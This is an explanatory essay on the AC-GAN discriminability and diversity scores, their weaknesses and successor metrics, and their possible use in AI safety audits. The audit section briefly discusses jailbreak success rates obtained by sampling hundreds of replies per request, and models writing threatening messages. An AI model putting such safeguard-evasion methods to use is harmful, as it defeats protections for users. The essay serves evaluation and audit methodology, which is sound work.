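# Class-conditional discriminability and diversity scores as a template for AI safety audits

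## What do the discriminability and diversity scores measure?

Class-conditional discriminability and within-class diversity are two scores for judging a generative model, a program that produces new images, text or other data. Discriminability is the share of outputs that a separate classifier assigns to the requested class, and within-class diversity is how much the outputs for the same class differ from each other. *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2016) introduced the pair to grade AC-GAN, an image generator. In a safety audit, outsiders or a separate internal team examine an AI system in a structured way and report evidence about its risks. The two scores might serve as a template for auditing systems that write text or code, but no published work appears to have tried this under that name, so assessing the idea has to start with how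 the scores work on images.

A class-conditional generator takes a class label as part of its input. Given the label "zebra", it should produce a picture of a different zebra on each run. A classifier does the reverse, taking an image and returning a label. The AC-GAN scores rely on a classifier called Inception, which learned its classes from the image collection ImageNet. According to *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018), ImageNet holds 1.2 million colour images in 1000 classes, and the network returns 1000 probabilities for each image, one per class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. In other domains, a person, a program test or another AI model might have to do this job. We can use the general word *recogniser* for whatever decides which class an output belongs to.

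Mode collapse is a characteristic failure of generators in which they produce only a few kinds of output. *PacGAN* (2017), a paper about preventing it, distinguishes two forms using the example of animal pictures. The generator may never produce lizards, or it may produce them only in one shade of green. A classifier can reveal that lizards are missing, since no output receives that label. But it labels any recognizable lizard "lizard" regardless of shade, so a second score is needed to detect the lack of variety.

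AC-GAN is a type of generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers, or "noise", into an image. The discriminator receives either a real image or a generated one and estimates which it is. In AC-GAN, the generator also receives a class label, and the discriminator also predicts the image's class through an extra output, the "auxiliary classifier" that gives AC-GAN its name. L_S is the log-likelihood of the correct source (real or generated), and L_C is the log-likelihood of the correct class. The discriminator trains to maximise L_S + L_C, and the generator trains to maximise L_C − L_S. Both objectives therefore reward images whose class is easy to identify, and the two networks compete only over whether an image passes for real.

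The auxiliary classifier plays no part in the scoring, and Inception is a different network. This matters because a generator trained to produce images that one classifier labels correctly will tend to do well with that classifier whatever its images are like.

Odena and colleagues found that quality dropped as they trained a fixed model on more classes, so they trained 100 models, each on 10 ImageNet classes. Every "AC-GAN" figure pools results from all 100 models, but Inception classified their images using all 1000 labels.

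### Discriminability

The discriminability of a class is the fraction of its generated images that Inception assigns to that class. If the generator is asked for n zebras and Inception's top label is "zebra" for k of them, the discriminability of the zebra class is k/n. The model's overall score is the average over classes. Random guessing among 1000 labels would be right 0.1% of the time.

Odena and colleagues had a narrower aim than general grading: they wanted to know whether a model that outputs 128 × 128 pixels really makes use of them. Interpolation can enlarge a 32 × 32 image by filling in new pixels from the values of their neighbours, but the result is blurry and contains no more information than the original. To test their model, they shrank its 128-pixel samples, enlarged them back to full size, and measured how far Inception's accuracy fell. If the fine detail carries information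 about the class, shrinking should destroy some of that information. They did the same with real ImageNet images.

| Images | Shrunk to 32 pixels | Shrunk to 64 pixels | At 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet images | 24% | 54% | 81% |
| Samples from the 128-pixel AC-GAN | 5.0% | 7.0% | 10.1% |

Accuracy on the samples halves when their resolution is reduced from 128 to 32 pixels. (The paper reports a 38% fall at 64 pixels, but a drop from 10.1% to 7.0% is a fall of 31%.) Each AC-GAN figure has a margin of ±2.0 points, so the difference between 7.0% and 10.1% is fairly weak evidence. The results for individual classes are better evidence, since accuracy was higher at 128 pixels than at 32 in 84.4% of them. Accuracy for a second AC-GAN, which produced 64-pixel images, levelled off at that resolution, as expected, and was lower there than for the larger model's samples shrunk to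 the same size.

The extra detail is therefore genuine, but accuracy is still low. Inception recognised 81% of real images and only 10.1% of AC-GAN's. Even real photographs shrunk to 32 pixels were recognised more than twice as often as AC-GAN's full-size images. The real images serve as a *reference set*, which is a set of real examples of each class, scored in the same way as the generated ones. Without their score, nobody could tell whether 10.1% reflected poor images or a poor recogniser.

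This reference set somewhat favours the real images, since they come from the collection on which Inception was trained. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), which introduced the generator BigGAN, measured the effect on a related score, the Inception Score. At 128 pixels, ImageNet's training images scored 233 and held-out images 166. The distortion is probably smaller for plain accuracy, given that Odena and colleagues quote 78.8% as Inception's average accuracy over the 1000 classes. Even with a correction of a few points, 10.1% would still be low.

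The obvious alternative to accuracy was the Inception Score. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) had recently proposed this score, which uses the same network and is high when each image receives a confident label and the labels vary across the whole set. Odena and colleagues preferred accuracy because it is a percentage, which is easier to interpret, and because it can be calculated for a single class. They also pointed out that accuracy tests whether a sample belongs to the intended class, and this reason matters most for audits. The Inception Score doesn't take into account which class was requested, so a generator that drew goldfish when asked for zebras and zebras when asked for goldfish would lose nothing on it, while its accuracy on both classes would be zero.

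These figures are all from 2016, and image generation has improved a lot since. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports an Inception Score of 282.0 for a class-conditional ImageNet generator, while Brock and colleagues had measured 234 for held-out real images at 256 pixels. (The FID in the title is another quality score, on which lower is better.) AC-GAN's results are now of interest for how they were measured. The AC-GAN paper itself called the measures ad hoc, and *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* (Odena, 2019) still found many proposals for evaluating GANs and little consensus.

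### Within-class diversity

A model can score high on accuracy and still be worthless as a generator. Suppose that it has memorised one training photograph per class and returns it on every request. If Inception labels that photograph correctly, the class scores 100%, so the model could beat the 81% that real images score. Odena and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure. The survey *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) explains that the Inception Score has the same weakness, since one plausible image per class is enough for a high value. *Learning Deep Energy Models* (2017) tested a similar case. Its baseline of 500 real images, each copied 100 times, received an Inception Score almost as high as that of the full training set.

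The remedy is to compare the outputs with each other. For each class, Odena and colleagues picked 100 random pairs of images, computed the similarity of each pair with MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity), and took the mean. *MRI Image Generation Based on Text Prompts* (2025) describes MS-SSIM as a weighted combination of comparisons between two images. It compares their contrast and structure at several scales, and also their luminance, or brightness, at the final scale. MS-SSIM is meant to predict how similar two images look to a person, so it is designed to discount differences that people hardly notice.

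The diversity score ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more similar images and therefore less diversity. A low mean indicates varied images, and a class that has collapsed to a single image scores 1.

Odena and colleagues found that the score tended to fall during training in classes that trained successfully, but rose where the generator collapsed, and they saw no recovery afterwards. The score also shows why they needed 100 models. When they increased the number of classes for one fixed model from 10 towards 100, the mean MS-SSIM of the ten classes they tracked soon passed 0.25, which no class of real images exceeds.

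The authors admitted to "abusing" MS-SSIM, which normally measures how much an image has been damaged, for instance by compression, by comparing it with the original. When two generated zebras are compared, neither is the original. The authors gave four reasons for using the measure anyway. Pairs with higher scores looked more alike to the eye. The comparisons stayed within one class, which makes them closer to the usual comparison between two versions of one picture. The scores did not cluster around zero, where the measure would have stopped distinguishing pairs. Finally, real images came out as more varied than generated ones, as expected.

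The measure rated real images as more varied, which is reassuring but shows only that it gets an easy case right. The point about bunching holds better for the generated images, whose mean score was 0.18, than for the real ones, whose mean of 0.05 was not far above the floor. MS-SSIM may therefore be poor at ranking real classes by their variety, even if it identifies collapsed ones well. That was a reasonable trade-off in 2016, when collapse was the main worry. The authors wanted to measure variety that a viewer would notice. They explicitly did not intend the score as an estimate of entropy, the statistical measure of how spread out the generator's outputs are in raw pixels, because entropy would rise with trivial changes of contrast.

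### The 84.7% headline

The best-known figure from the paper is that 84.7% of the classes have samples with a diversity comparable to that of real ImageNet data. The test is lenient. The threshold was 0.25, the highest mean MS-SSIM among the 1000 classes of real images, which is the score of the least varied class. A generated class passed if it scored below 0.25, and 847 did. The body of the paper describes the result more exactly than the abstract does: in 84.7% of classes, the samples vary more than the images in the least varied real class.

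The averages are less favorable, at 0.18 for the samples and 0.05 for real images. A generated class with a score of 0.24 counts as a success although its images are far more alike than those of a typical real class. The paper also plots each generated class against its real counterpart, which is the fairer comparison, but the headline percentage does not use it. The threshold is also fragile because it depends on a single class. If ImageNet happened to contain one class full of near-duplicates, the threshold and the percentage would both rise with no change in the generator.

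The bar for "comparable" diversity is so low that a generator could pass by memorising five ordinary photographs per class and returning one at random. Two draws from a class would be the same photograph one time in five, and that pair would score 1. The other four times, the pair would score about 0.05, the average for real images. The mean would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, which passes. If Inception labelled all the memorised photographs correctly, the generator would also have perfect accuracy.

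The two scores together rule out little more than the crudest memorisation, so Odena and colleagues used other methods to look for subtler forms. They compared AC-GAN samples with the nearest training images, measured by pixel differences, and found no resemblance. They also moved gradually from one noise input to another and saw the images change smoothly, whereas the images from a model that had only stored its training data might be expected to change abruptly.

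Newer generators come much closer to the variety of real data but don't quite match it. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, mostly study text but include ImageNet generators. Their score is a kind of entropy that can be read as an effective number of distinguishable outputs, so here a higher score does mean more variety. Real images scored 54.15, the more recent generator DiT-XL-2 scored 49.95, and BigGAN scored only 17.04. Comparing the generators directly with real data shows the remaining gap, which a pass mark set at the least varied class would have hidden.

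### The two scores together

The diversity score can also mislead, because MS-SSIM compares images with each other and ignores what they depict. A class of varied smears can therefore score as diverse. This makes the two scores more informative together than either is alone. Odena and colleagues divided the classes at the 0.25 threshold and found that 74% of the low-diversity classes had an accuracy of 1% or less, while 78% of the other classes had an accuracy above 1%. They concluded that GANs that lose variety are also the most likely to produce poor images, and that AC-GAN does not achieve variety at the expense of discriminability.

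Classes with low diversity were more likely to have low accuracy, but 1% is a very low threshold, ten times the rate expected from blind guessing and about an eightieth of the accuracy on real images. The percentages imply that about 113 of the 153 classes with low diversity had an accuracy of 1% or less, as did about 186 of the 847 classes that passed the diversity test. Inception therefore recognised at most one image in a hundred in roughly 300 of the 1000 classes, and most of those classes had passed the diversity test.

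The correlation between the two scores is harder to interpret, because the paper gives it as "r² = −0.16" and the square of a real number cannot be negative. If the intended value was r = −0.16, then r² is about 0.03, and differences in diversity account for almost none of the differences in accuracy. If r² is 0.16 and the minus sign only indicates the direction of the relation, then r is −0.4, a moderate correlation. Both readings fit the statement that classes with more similar images tend to have lower accuracy, but the tendency is considerably stronger under the second.

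We also should not expect every generator to show the AC-GAN pattern, in which discriminability and diversity go together. Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and clean it up step by step. Users can adjust the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image has to follow the label or prompt. Stronger guidance narrows the range of images. *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) proves, for an idealised model, that a closer match always moves the outputs further from what the model would ordinarily produce for that label, and that each further gain requires a larger shift than the last.

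The two findings are compatible. AC-GAN's classes differ mainly in whether training succeeded, and a failed class tends to have both low discriminability and low diversity. With a guided diffusion model, the operator can trade one quality for the other after training, so a rise in discriminability may reflect only a higher guidance setting and may come with a loss of diversity. This is a good reason to report both scores for the same samples at the same settings. Such pairs of scores are still in use. *Free-support Wasserstein Resampling in Sequential Monte Carlo* (Li, Meng and Liu, 2026) combines classifier accuracy for each class with a perceptual distance between images of the same class.

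Odena and colleagues said little about other domains, and their comments concern the resolution experiment rather than the pair of scores. They thought the method, broadly defined, would work for any type of synthesis model, as long as there is an easily computable notion of sample quality and some way to reduce the output's resolution. Their only example was audio synthesis.

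## How far can the two scores be trusted on images?

Images are the easiest setting for the two scores. ImageNet comes with a list of classes, good classifiers already exist, and there are plenty of real photographs to use as a reference set. Problems that appear with images are likely to be worse in domains that lack these advantages.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported such a pair of scores in a comparison of ways to steer a diffusion model towards a requested class. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs), which have ten classes each, and ran every method 100 times per class, with 16 to 128 images per run. Their perceptual distance was LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, so a higher value here means more variety. Their method beat the baseline on both scores.

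They also used two measures besides these scores. One divides the average distance between images from different runs by the average distance between images within a run. A ratio well above 1 means that each run's images are concentrated in a different part of the class, which the diversity score for a single run cannot show.

### What the Inception Score mixes together

The Inception Score, which Odena and colleagues passed over in favour of accuracy, has this formula:

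IS = exp( E_x [ D_KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

Here p(y|x) is the list of class probabilities that the classifier returns for image x, and p(y) is the average of these lists over all generated images. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first list differs from the second. E_x averages this divergence over images, and the exponential makes the score range from 1 to the number of classes.

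Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, split the score in two. Let c be the requested class and p(y|c) the average list of probabilities over the images generated for it. Then:

between-class score = exp( E_c [ D_KL( p(y|c) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

within-class score = exp( E_c E_x|c [ D_KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|c) ) ] )

The product of the between-class and within-class scores is provably equal to the Inception Score. The between-class score is high when different requests lead to different predicted labels, and the within-class score is high when the same request leads to many different labels. Suppose there are ten classes and every image clearly belongs to one of them. A generator that always draws the requested class has a between-class score of 10 and a within-class score of 1. These values are swapped for a generator that ignores the request and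 picks a class at random, so both generators have an Inception Score of 10.

A high within-class score is therefore bad, even though diversity within a class is good, because the score measures how much the classifier's labels vary across images requested from the same class. If ten requests for a zebra produce images that the classifier labels as zebras, horses and goldfish, the score rises because the generator has missed the class. Ten different zebras that the classifier confidently labels "zebra" get the minimum score of 1, and so do ten copies of one zebra. Neither factor can detect mode collapse within a class, so Benny and colleagues left both out of their mode-collapse simulations.

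Their results on CIFAR-10 show that two models can have similar products but very different between-class scores. SGAN, which they had adapted to accept class labels, had an Inception Score of 6.84, close to AC-GAN's 7.01. But SGAN's between-class score was 2.71, compared with 6.36 for AC-GAN, and a classifier found the requested class in only 11.3% of SGAN's images, barely more than the 10% expected by chance.

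Accuracy can also give unconvincing images too high a discriminability score, as the same data show. InfoGAN, which has to discover the classes without labels, reached 65.7% accuracy, not far behind the 69.5% of CGAN, an early conditional model. But when twenty people with knowledge of the field rated how well the images matched their class on a scale from 1 to 10, they gave InfoGAN 4.2 and CGAN 7.0. Benny and colleagues point out that an image counts as correct if the requested class gets even slightly more probability than any other class, whether or not the image really depicts it.

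However, the between-class score could not replace accuracy. A generator that swaps zebras and goldfish would still get a perfect score, because the two requests lead to different labels.

### Training a classifier on the generated images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones directly. It takes the 2048 numbers in Inception's last hidden layer as a description of each image, and then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these descriptions for real (r) and generated (g) images:

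FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

A lower FID is better. The covariance reflects how widely the images vary, so FID should respond to missing variety, but it normally pools all the classes. Benny and colleagues also averaged the FID of the separate classes. When they shrank the pool of images for a single class to less than 2% of its original size, this version reacted more strongly than the ordinary FID. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, far too few to estimate a covariance among 2048 features, so they had to average over random subsets of 50 features.

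In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) reversed the accuracy test by training a classifier only on generated images and testing it on real ones. The table shows how often the classifier's first guess was right at 256 × 256 pixels. BigGAN-deep is a deeper version of BigGAN, and VQ-VAE-2 is a generator that does not use adversarial training. Truncation limits how far BigGAN-deep's noise input can be from the centre of its range. Low truncation values give cleaner images that are more alike.

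| Training images | Inception Score | FID | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 332 | 2.5 | 73.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 339 | 20.8 | 5.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 215 | 7.4 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 109 | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 43 | 38.1 | 54.8% |

Even with BigGAN-deep at its best setting, the classifier lost 41.6% of the accuracy it had when trained on real images. On the easier top-5 test, which accepts the right class anywhere among the five best guesses, it lost 27.9%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two percentages.) Across the truncation settings, accuracy had a correlation of −0.86 with the Inception Score, so a better Inception Score went with lower accuracy. The correlation with FID was only 0.16. VQ-VAE-2 had a far worse Inception Score and FID than BigGAN-deep but much higher classifier accuracy.

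The test catches missing variety because the classifier has to learn each class from the generated images. If a generator produces only green lizards, its discriminability can be perfect, but a classifier trained on its images has no examples of brown lizards and will misclassify many real ones. The row for truncation 0.2 shows the extreme case, where the generated images have a higher Inception Score than real photographs, but a classifier trained on them learns almost nothing that helps it classify real photographs.

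A classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real validation images from four classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula). According to Ravuri and Vinyals, nobody had previously reported these failures.

Two kinds of bad generator can pass: one that has memorised the training set, and one that produces faithful images some of the time and unrelated noise the rest. Recognition accuracy would expose the noise, so the two tests complement each other, but neither would catch the memorisation. The BigGAN-deep figures are also out of date. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), a diffusion model reached 69.2% on the same test.

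### Precision, recall and the sanity checks

Precision and recall for generators do without class labels. A neural network first turns each image into a point in a feature space. Around every real image we then draw a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbour, and do the same among the generated images. With M generated and N real images:

precision = (1/M) × number of generated images inside the ball of some real image

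recall = (1/N) × number of real images inside the ball of some generated image

Precision is a rough counterpart of discriminability, since it measures whether outputs look like real examples. Recall is a stricter test than the AC-GAN diversity score, which is based on MS-SSIM. Varied smears can score as diverse on MS-SSIM, but they should add little to recall because few real images lie near them.

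Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six such pairs, each made up of a fidelity metric, which measures how realistic the outputs are, and a diversity metric, which measures how much of the real data they cover. The tests used artificial data for which the right behaviour is known. In one check, nine of ten clusters disappear from the synthetic data. In another, the real and synthetic data differ in only one of many dimensions. The totals below show how many of the 30 pass criteria in the result tables each metric met.

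| Pair | Fidelity metric: passes of 30 | Diversity metric: passes of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Improved precision and recall | 11 | 9 |
| Density and coverage | 18 | 13 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 11 | 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 13 | 10 |

The totals are only a rough guide, because most checks contribute more than one criterion and a few matter only for tables of numbers. Some individual failures are more informative. In the mode-collapse check, where the real data form two clusters and the synthetic data form one broad cluster covering both, none of the six diversity metrics passed the basic criterion. Coverage and probabilistic recall did pass that criterion when whole clusters disappeared, whether the nine went one at a time or all together.

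Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can show whether a model is good in absolute terms, rather than just better than another model. Density, for example, is about 1 when real and synthetic data have the same distribution, but it rose to around 200 in some checks where the distributions differed. This is a serious limitation for audits, which often have to judge a single system by itself.

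Räisä and colleagues also respond to the objection that artificial data are unrealistic. They argue that simple data isolate one fault at a time, and that a metric that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complex data. A critic might also dispute particular checks, but would have to discard a great many before any metric did well. The most reasonable objection is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. Räisä and colleagues agree, but insist that users know the flaws, since a single failure case in the real data can make the whole result meaningless.

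The reply about artificial data is only partly convincing. It shows that the metrics are fragile, but not how often image data contain the conditions that break them. The checks also did not cover classifier accuracy or MS-SSIM, so they are evidence against the AC-GAN pair only by analogy. Evidence from real images is more useful.

### Chamfer distance

Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) provide some of that evidence in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, along with a small geometric counterexample. Their real data are the five corners of a regular pentagon. The "generated" data are the corners of a slightly larger pentagon, turned by 36 degrees, plus the point at the centre. The two sets share no points, yet with k = 1 both precision and recall are a perfect 1. The corners are so far apart that the ball around each one reaches past the centre, and together the balls cover every point of the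 other set. The Fréchet distance, which underlies FID, is also perfect, at 0, because the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

For their test on photographs, they used real ImageNet images in place of an ideal generator's output. With 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 images, recall was 0.52, 0.49 and 0.50. They count this as a failure, because a denser sample should cover the reference set better.

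That criticism is debatable. Räisä and colleagues instead want a metric that stabilizes once the sample is large enough, so that results from samples of different sizes can be compared. The bigger problem is that these real photographs have a recall of about 0.5, so a recall of 0.5 doesn't mean that a generator covers half of the real data. Recall also depends heavily on k. When Vashist and colleagues changed k from 1 to 3, recall for one recent generator rose from 0.44 to 0.70, and at k = 100 it reached 0.98.

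Recall does respond to large losses of diversity. Cutting the stand-in images from 1000 classes to 100 lowered it from 0.71 to 0.36 (at k = 3). But it was misleading in a subtler case. When all the classes remained but one tenth of them supplied 90% of the images, recall rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74.

Their alternative, Chamfer distance, drops the balls and uses the distances themselves:

fidelity = average distance from each generated image to its nearest real image

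coverage = average distance from each real image to its nearest generated image

Lower is better for both scores. Coverage improved from 10.57 to 9.56 as the number of stand-in images grew, and worsened from 10.09 to 11.14 when the classes were unequal. Because each score is an average over individual images, it is easy to break down by class and trace to the worst examples. Two recent generators were much better at cheeseburgers than at hot-air balloons, which BigGAN-deep had also generated poorly.

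Chamfer distance has no fixed upper bound. Its values change with the feature network, and coverage depends on the number of samples, so comparisons require the same network and sample size. A generator that copies images from the reference set would have a fidelity distance of zero. The measure is new, and the evidence in its favour comes from the people who proposed it.

### Optimising against the recogniser

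All these tests assume that the generator was not built to do well on them. That assumption is doubtful for AC-GAN, because its training rewards images that a classifier can label easily. Shu, Bui and Ermon first showed, in *AC-GAN Learns a Biased Distribution*, that this training tends to make the generator produce too few images near class boundaries, where the right label is uncertain.

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, trace the problem to a term missing from the objective, a conditional entropy that measures how uncertain the label remains once the image is known. Real data contain some ambiguous images, and a faithful generator should produce them at the same rate, but without this term nothing offsets the reward for certainty. The paper proves that even if the generated images as a whole match the real ones, the classifier part of the objective is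 best satisfied when each image belongs entirely to the class the classifier considers most likely. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (2021) extends the result to the original AC-GAN, whose classifier also trains on generated images, and *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning* (2022) gives two more examples in which the bias is provable.

Gong and colleagues showed this effect with handwritten digits. They built one class from equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and another from equal numbers of 0s and 2s. Half of all the images were 0s, which don't help identify the class. As they increased the weight of the classifier term, AC-GAN produced fewer 0s. Their own model, which restores the missing term, kept the proportion of 0s close to half at every weight.

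The loss of diversity depends on the data. Viewers in Benny and colleagues' study rated the diversity of AC-GAN's CIFAR-10 images at 7.4, against 7.5 for CGAN, so they saw hardly any loss with ten fairly distinct classes. Gong and colleagues describe a problem that grows with the number of classes, which matches what Odena and colleagues saw when they trained one fixed model on more classes.

Scoring the images with a separate network, as Odena and colleagues did with Inception, only partly solves this. Almost any classifier will struggle with an ambiguous image, so a generator that avoids such images will score higher even on networks it never trained against. Inception's accuracy on real images is 81%, partly because some photographs are unclear and some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. If a generator scored 95%, the most likely explanation would be that it leaves out the difficult cases.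 Diversity should therefore be checked more closely when a generator's discriminability score is higher than the reference set's.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, found a practical way to train generators directly on FID. One of their models, which produces an image in a single step, scored 0.72, while held-out real photographs score 1.68. By this measure the generated images are closer to the training data than real photographs are, although Yang and colleagues note that people can still tell the best generators' images from real ones.

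Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call the resulting failure "Fréchet hacking". In one training run, the Fréchet score on Inception's features improved by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the same score on the features of CLIP, a network not used in the training, became 8.5% worse. They also froze a finished generator and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower its FID when added to every image. The pattern lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it left visible artefacts.

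Training on a score can also produce real improvement. Vashist and colleagues measured two generators before and after training on FID, using two Chamfer distances computed with a different feature network. Both generators ended with an FID of 0.39, so FID no longer distinguished them, but the Chamfer distances did. One generator had improved on both distances. The other had become worse on both, although it had also gone from 99 generation steps to one.

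A score is thus most informative when the developer has not trained against the recogniser that produces it. Changing the recogniser over time may also help. Gao and colleagues reduced the hacking by training a second network alongside the generator to keep finding new differences between real and generated images. The same concern applies to less direct optimisation. The sampler that Li and colleagues used steers each image with a classifier's estimate for the requested label. If that classifier also measured accuracy, a high score would partly reflect how strongly it had steered the images.

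## What has to be replaced to use the scores in a safety audit?

Discriminability and diversity scores can help only with the part of a safety audit in which auditors run a model and examine its outputs. Auditors may also read internal documents, interview staff and check who has access to a system.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in which they promised to submit to audits. Each company is to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have until December 31 to hire the auditors and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews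 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

An auditor who checks internal controls might never score the model itself. But some controls, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, are hard to assess without counting how often they fail, and the AC-GAN scores might be useful for those.

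### The five parts

The scores need five ingredients, several of which Odena and colleagues could take ready-made from ImageNet. The right-hand column shows what would replace them in an audit of whether a chatbot writes threatening messages on request.

| Part | AC-GAN | Audit for threatening messages |
|---|---|---|
| Requested class | An ImageNet label | A request for a threatening message |
| Recogniser | Inception | A person, AI judge or guard model that decides whether the reply is a threat |
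| Similarity measure | MS-SSIM | A measure of how alike two texts are |
| Reference set | Real ImageNet images | Messages that people have already labelled as threats or harmless |
| Sampling rule | 100 random pairs per class for diversity | The number of requests, replies per request and pairs, and the model's settings |

An AI judge is a language model instructed to label or score the outputs of another model. A guard model is a classifier trained to flag unsafe text and often to name the category of harm.

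An ImageNet label leaves little doubt about what the generator should draw, but a request that is meant to be harmful may turn out to be harmless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 prompts from an earlier study, all of which were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy if a model had complied. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. When a model answers the harmless prompts, its answers can still raise the reported rate of harm.

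The sampling rule matters because a "rate of harm" can mean either the share of replies that are harmful or the share of requests that lead to at least one harmful reply. In a published comparison of two ways to get around a model's safeguards, researchers drew 392 replies per request for one method and picked the most promising, but drew only one reply for the other. They reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these figures don't show which method works better. Even if only 1% of the replies to a request are harmful, a batch of 392 contains at least one harmful reply 98% of the time.

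Discriminability is a share of outputs, so an audit that follows the template should report the share of replies that are harmful. The share of requests that get at least one harmful reply is also useful, since a determined user can keep trying, but it has to be reported with the number of attempts per request.

### A favourable case: time series

Koochali, Walch and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain*, adapted the Inception Score and FID from images to time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heart traces. They compared the adapted scores with two tests based on classification accuracy. One trains a classifier on real data and applies it to generated data, which is discriminability under another name. The other trains a classifier on generated data and tests it on real data, as Ravuri and Vinyals did for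 images.

Koochali and colleagues had two advantages that an auditor will often lack. The UCR archive offered 128 labelled classification datasets, and the InceptionTime classifier was already known to perform well on them. The datasets differed too much for one trained network to handle them all, so the researchers trained InceptionTime separately on each and kept only the 80 datasets on which it reached at least 80% accuracy. Real series not used in training served as the reference set, and the score on these series was the best that a generator could be expected to reach.

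An auditor can't copy the selection step. Koochali and colleagues could drop 48 datasets, more than a third of the archive, because they were studying the scores and not any particular dataset. If an auditor dropped every kind of harm that the recogniser handles badly, the audit might miss the harms that are hardest to detect in use.

Koochali and colleagues tested the scores by damaging real data in known ways. When they removed whole classes, the accuracy of the classifier trained on real data barely changed on most datasets, even when only one class was left. This is partly a result of the set-up, since removed series cannot be misclassified. With AC-GAN, however, researchers request each class in turn, so if the generator can't produce one, it returns something else and accuracy falls.

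The more informative test, for mode collapse, replaced every series in a class with the average of that class. Accuracy fell on some datasets, but on others the classifier still assigned the average to the right class, so the collapse went undetected. The classifier trained on generated data detected the collapse on most datasets. These results suggest that the port needed a counterpart to MS-SSIM, which it lacked.

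### Which direction is good?

High discriminability and high diversity are both desirable in an image generator. In an audit, it depends on whose outputs the auditor is scoring.

Auditors often have one language model write test cases for another. If they ask for 100 conversations in which a user fishes for flattery, they want all 100 to fit that description and to differ from each other. Both scores should be high, as they should for pictures of zebras.

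The scores mean something different for the *target model*, whose behaviour the audit examines. If the auditor asks it for threatening messages, discriminability is the share of replies that really are threats, which is the rate of harm and should be low. Diversity describes how broad the failure is. Twenty threats with almost the same wording suggest a narrow weakness that the developer may be able to fix with a small change, while twenty very different threats suggest that the model will generally write them when asked. But a model with low diversity can still do a lot of damage if it gives the same dangerous instructions to everyone who asks.

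Refusals complicate the diversity score. Odena and colleagues drew random pairs from all the images generated for a class, whether or not Inception classified them correctly. If an auditor did this with a target model that refuses 98 of 100 requests, nearly every pair would consist of two refusals. Because refusals tend to be worded alike, the model would appear to suffer from mode collapse even though it was behaving well.

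The auditor should therefore compare only the replies that match the requested class, but there may be very few of them. With k matches there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 2 matches in 100 replies give a single pair, which is almost no evidence about the average similarity. An auditor needs at least 15 matches to get the 100 pairs per class that Odena and colleagues used. At a harm rate of 2%, that takes about 750 replies. Even then, all the pairs come from the same 15 texts, so one unusual text affects 14 pairs.

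### Correcting for the recogniser's mistakes

When harm is rare, a recogniser's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections. Suppose that a fraction p of the replies are truly harmful. The recogniser flags a share s of the harmful replies (its hit rate) and a share f of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The share of all replies that it flags is then

a = ps + (1 − p)f

Subtracting f from both sides gives a − f = p(s − f), and therefore

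p = (a − f) / (s − f)

Suppose an AI judge flags 13% of a target model's replies, with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The true rate of harm is then (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 5%, less than half the flagged rate. If the false-alarm rate is really 12%, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.58, or about 1.7%, so a two-point difference in the false-alarm rate cuts the estimate by about two thirds. At a false-alarm rate of 14%, the formula gives an impossible negative rate, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

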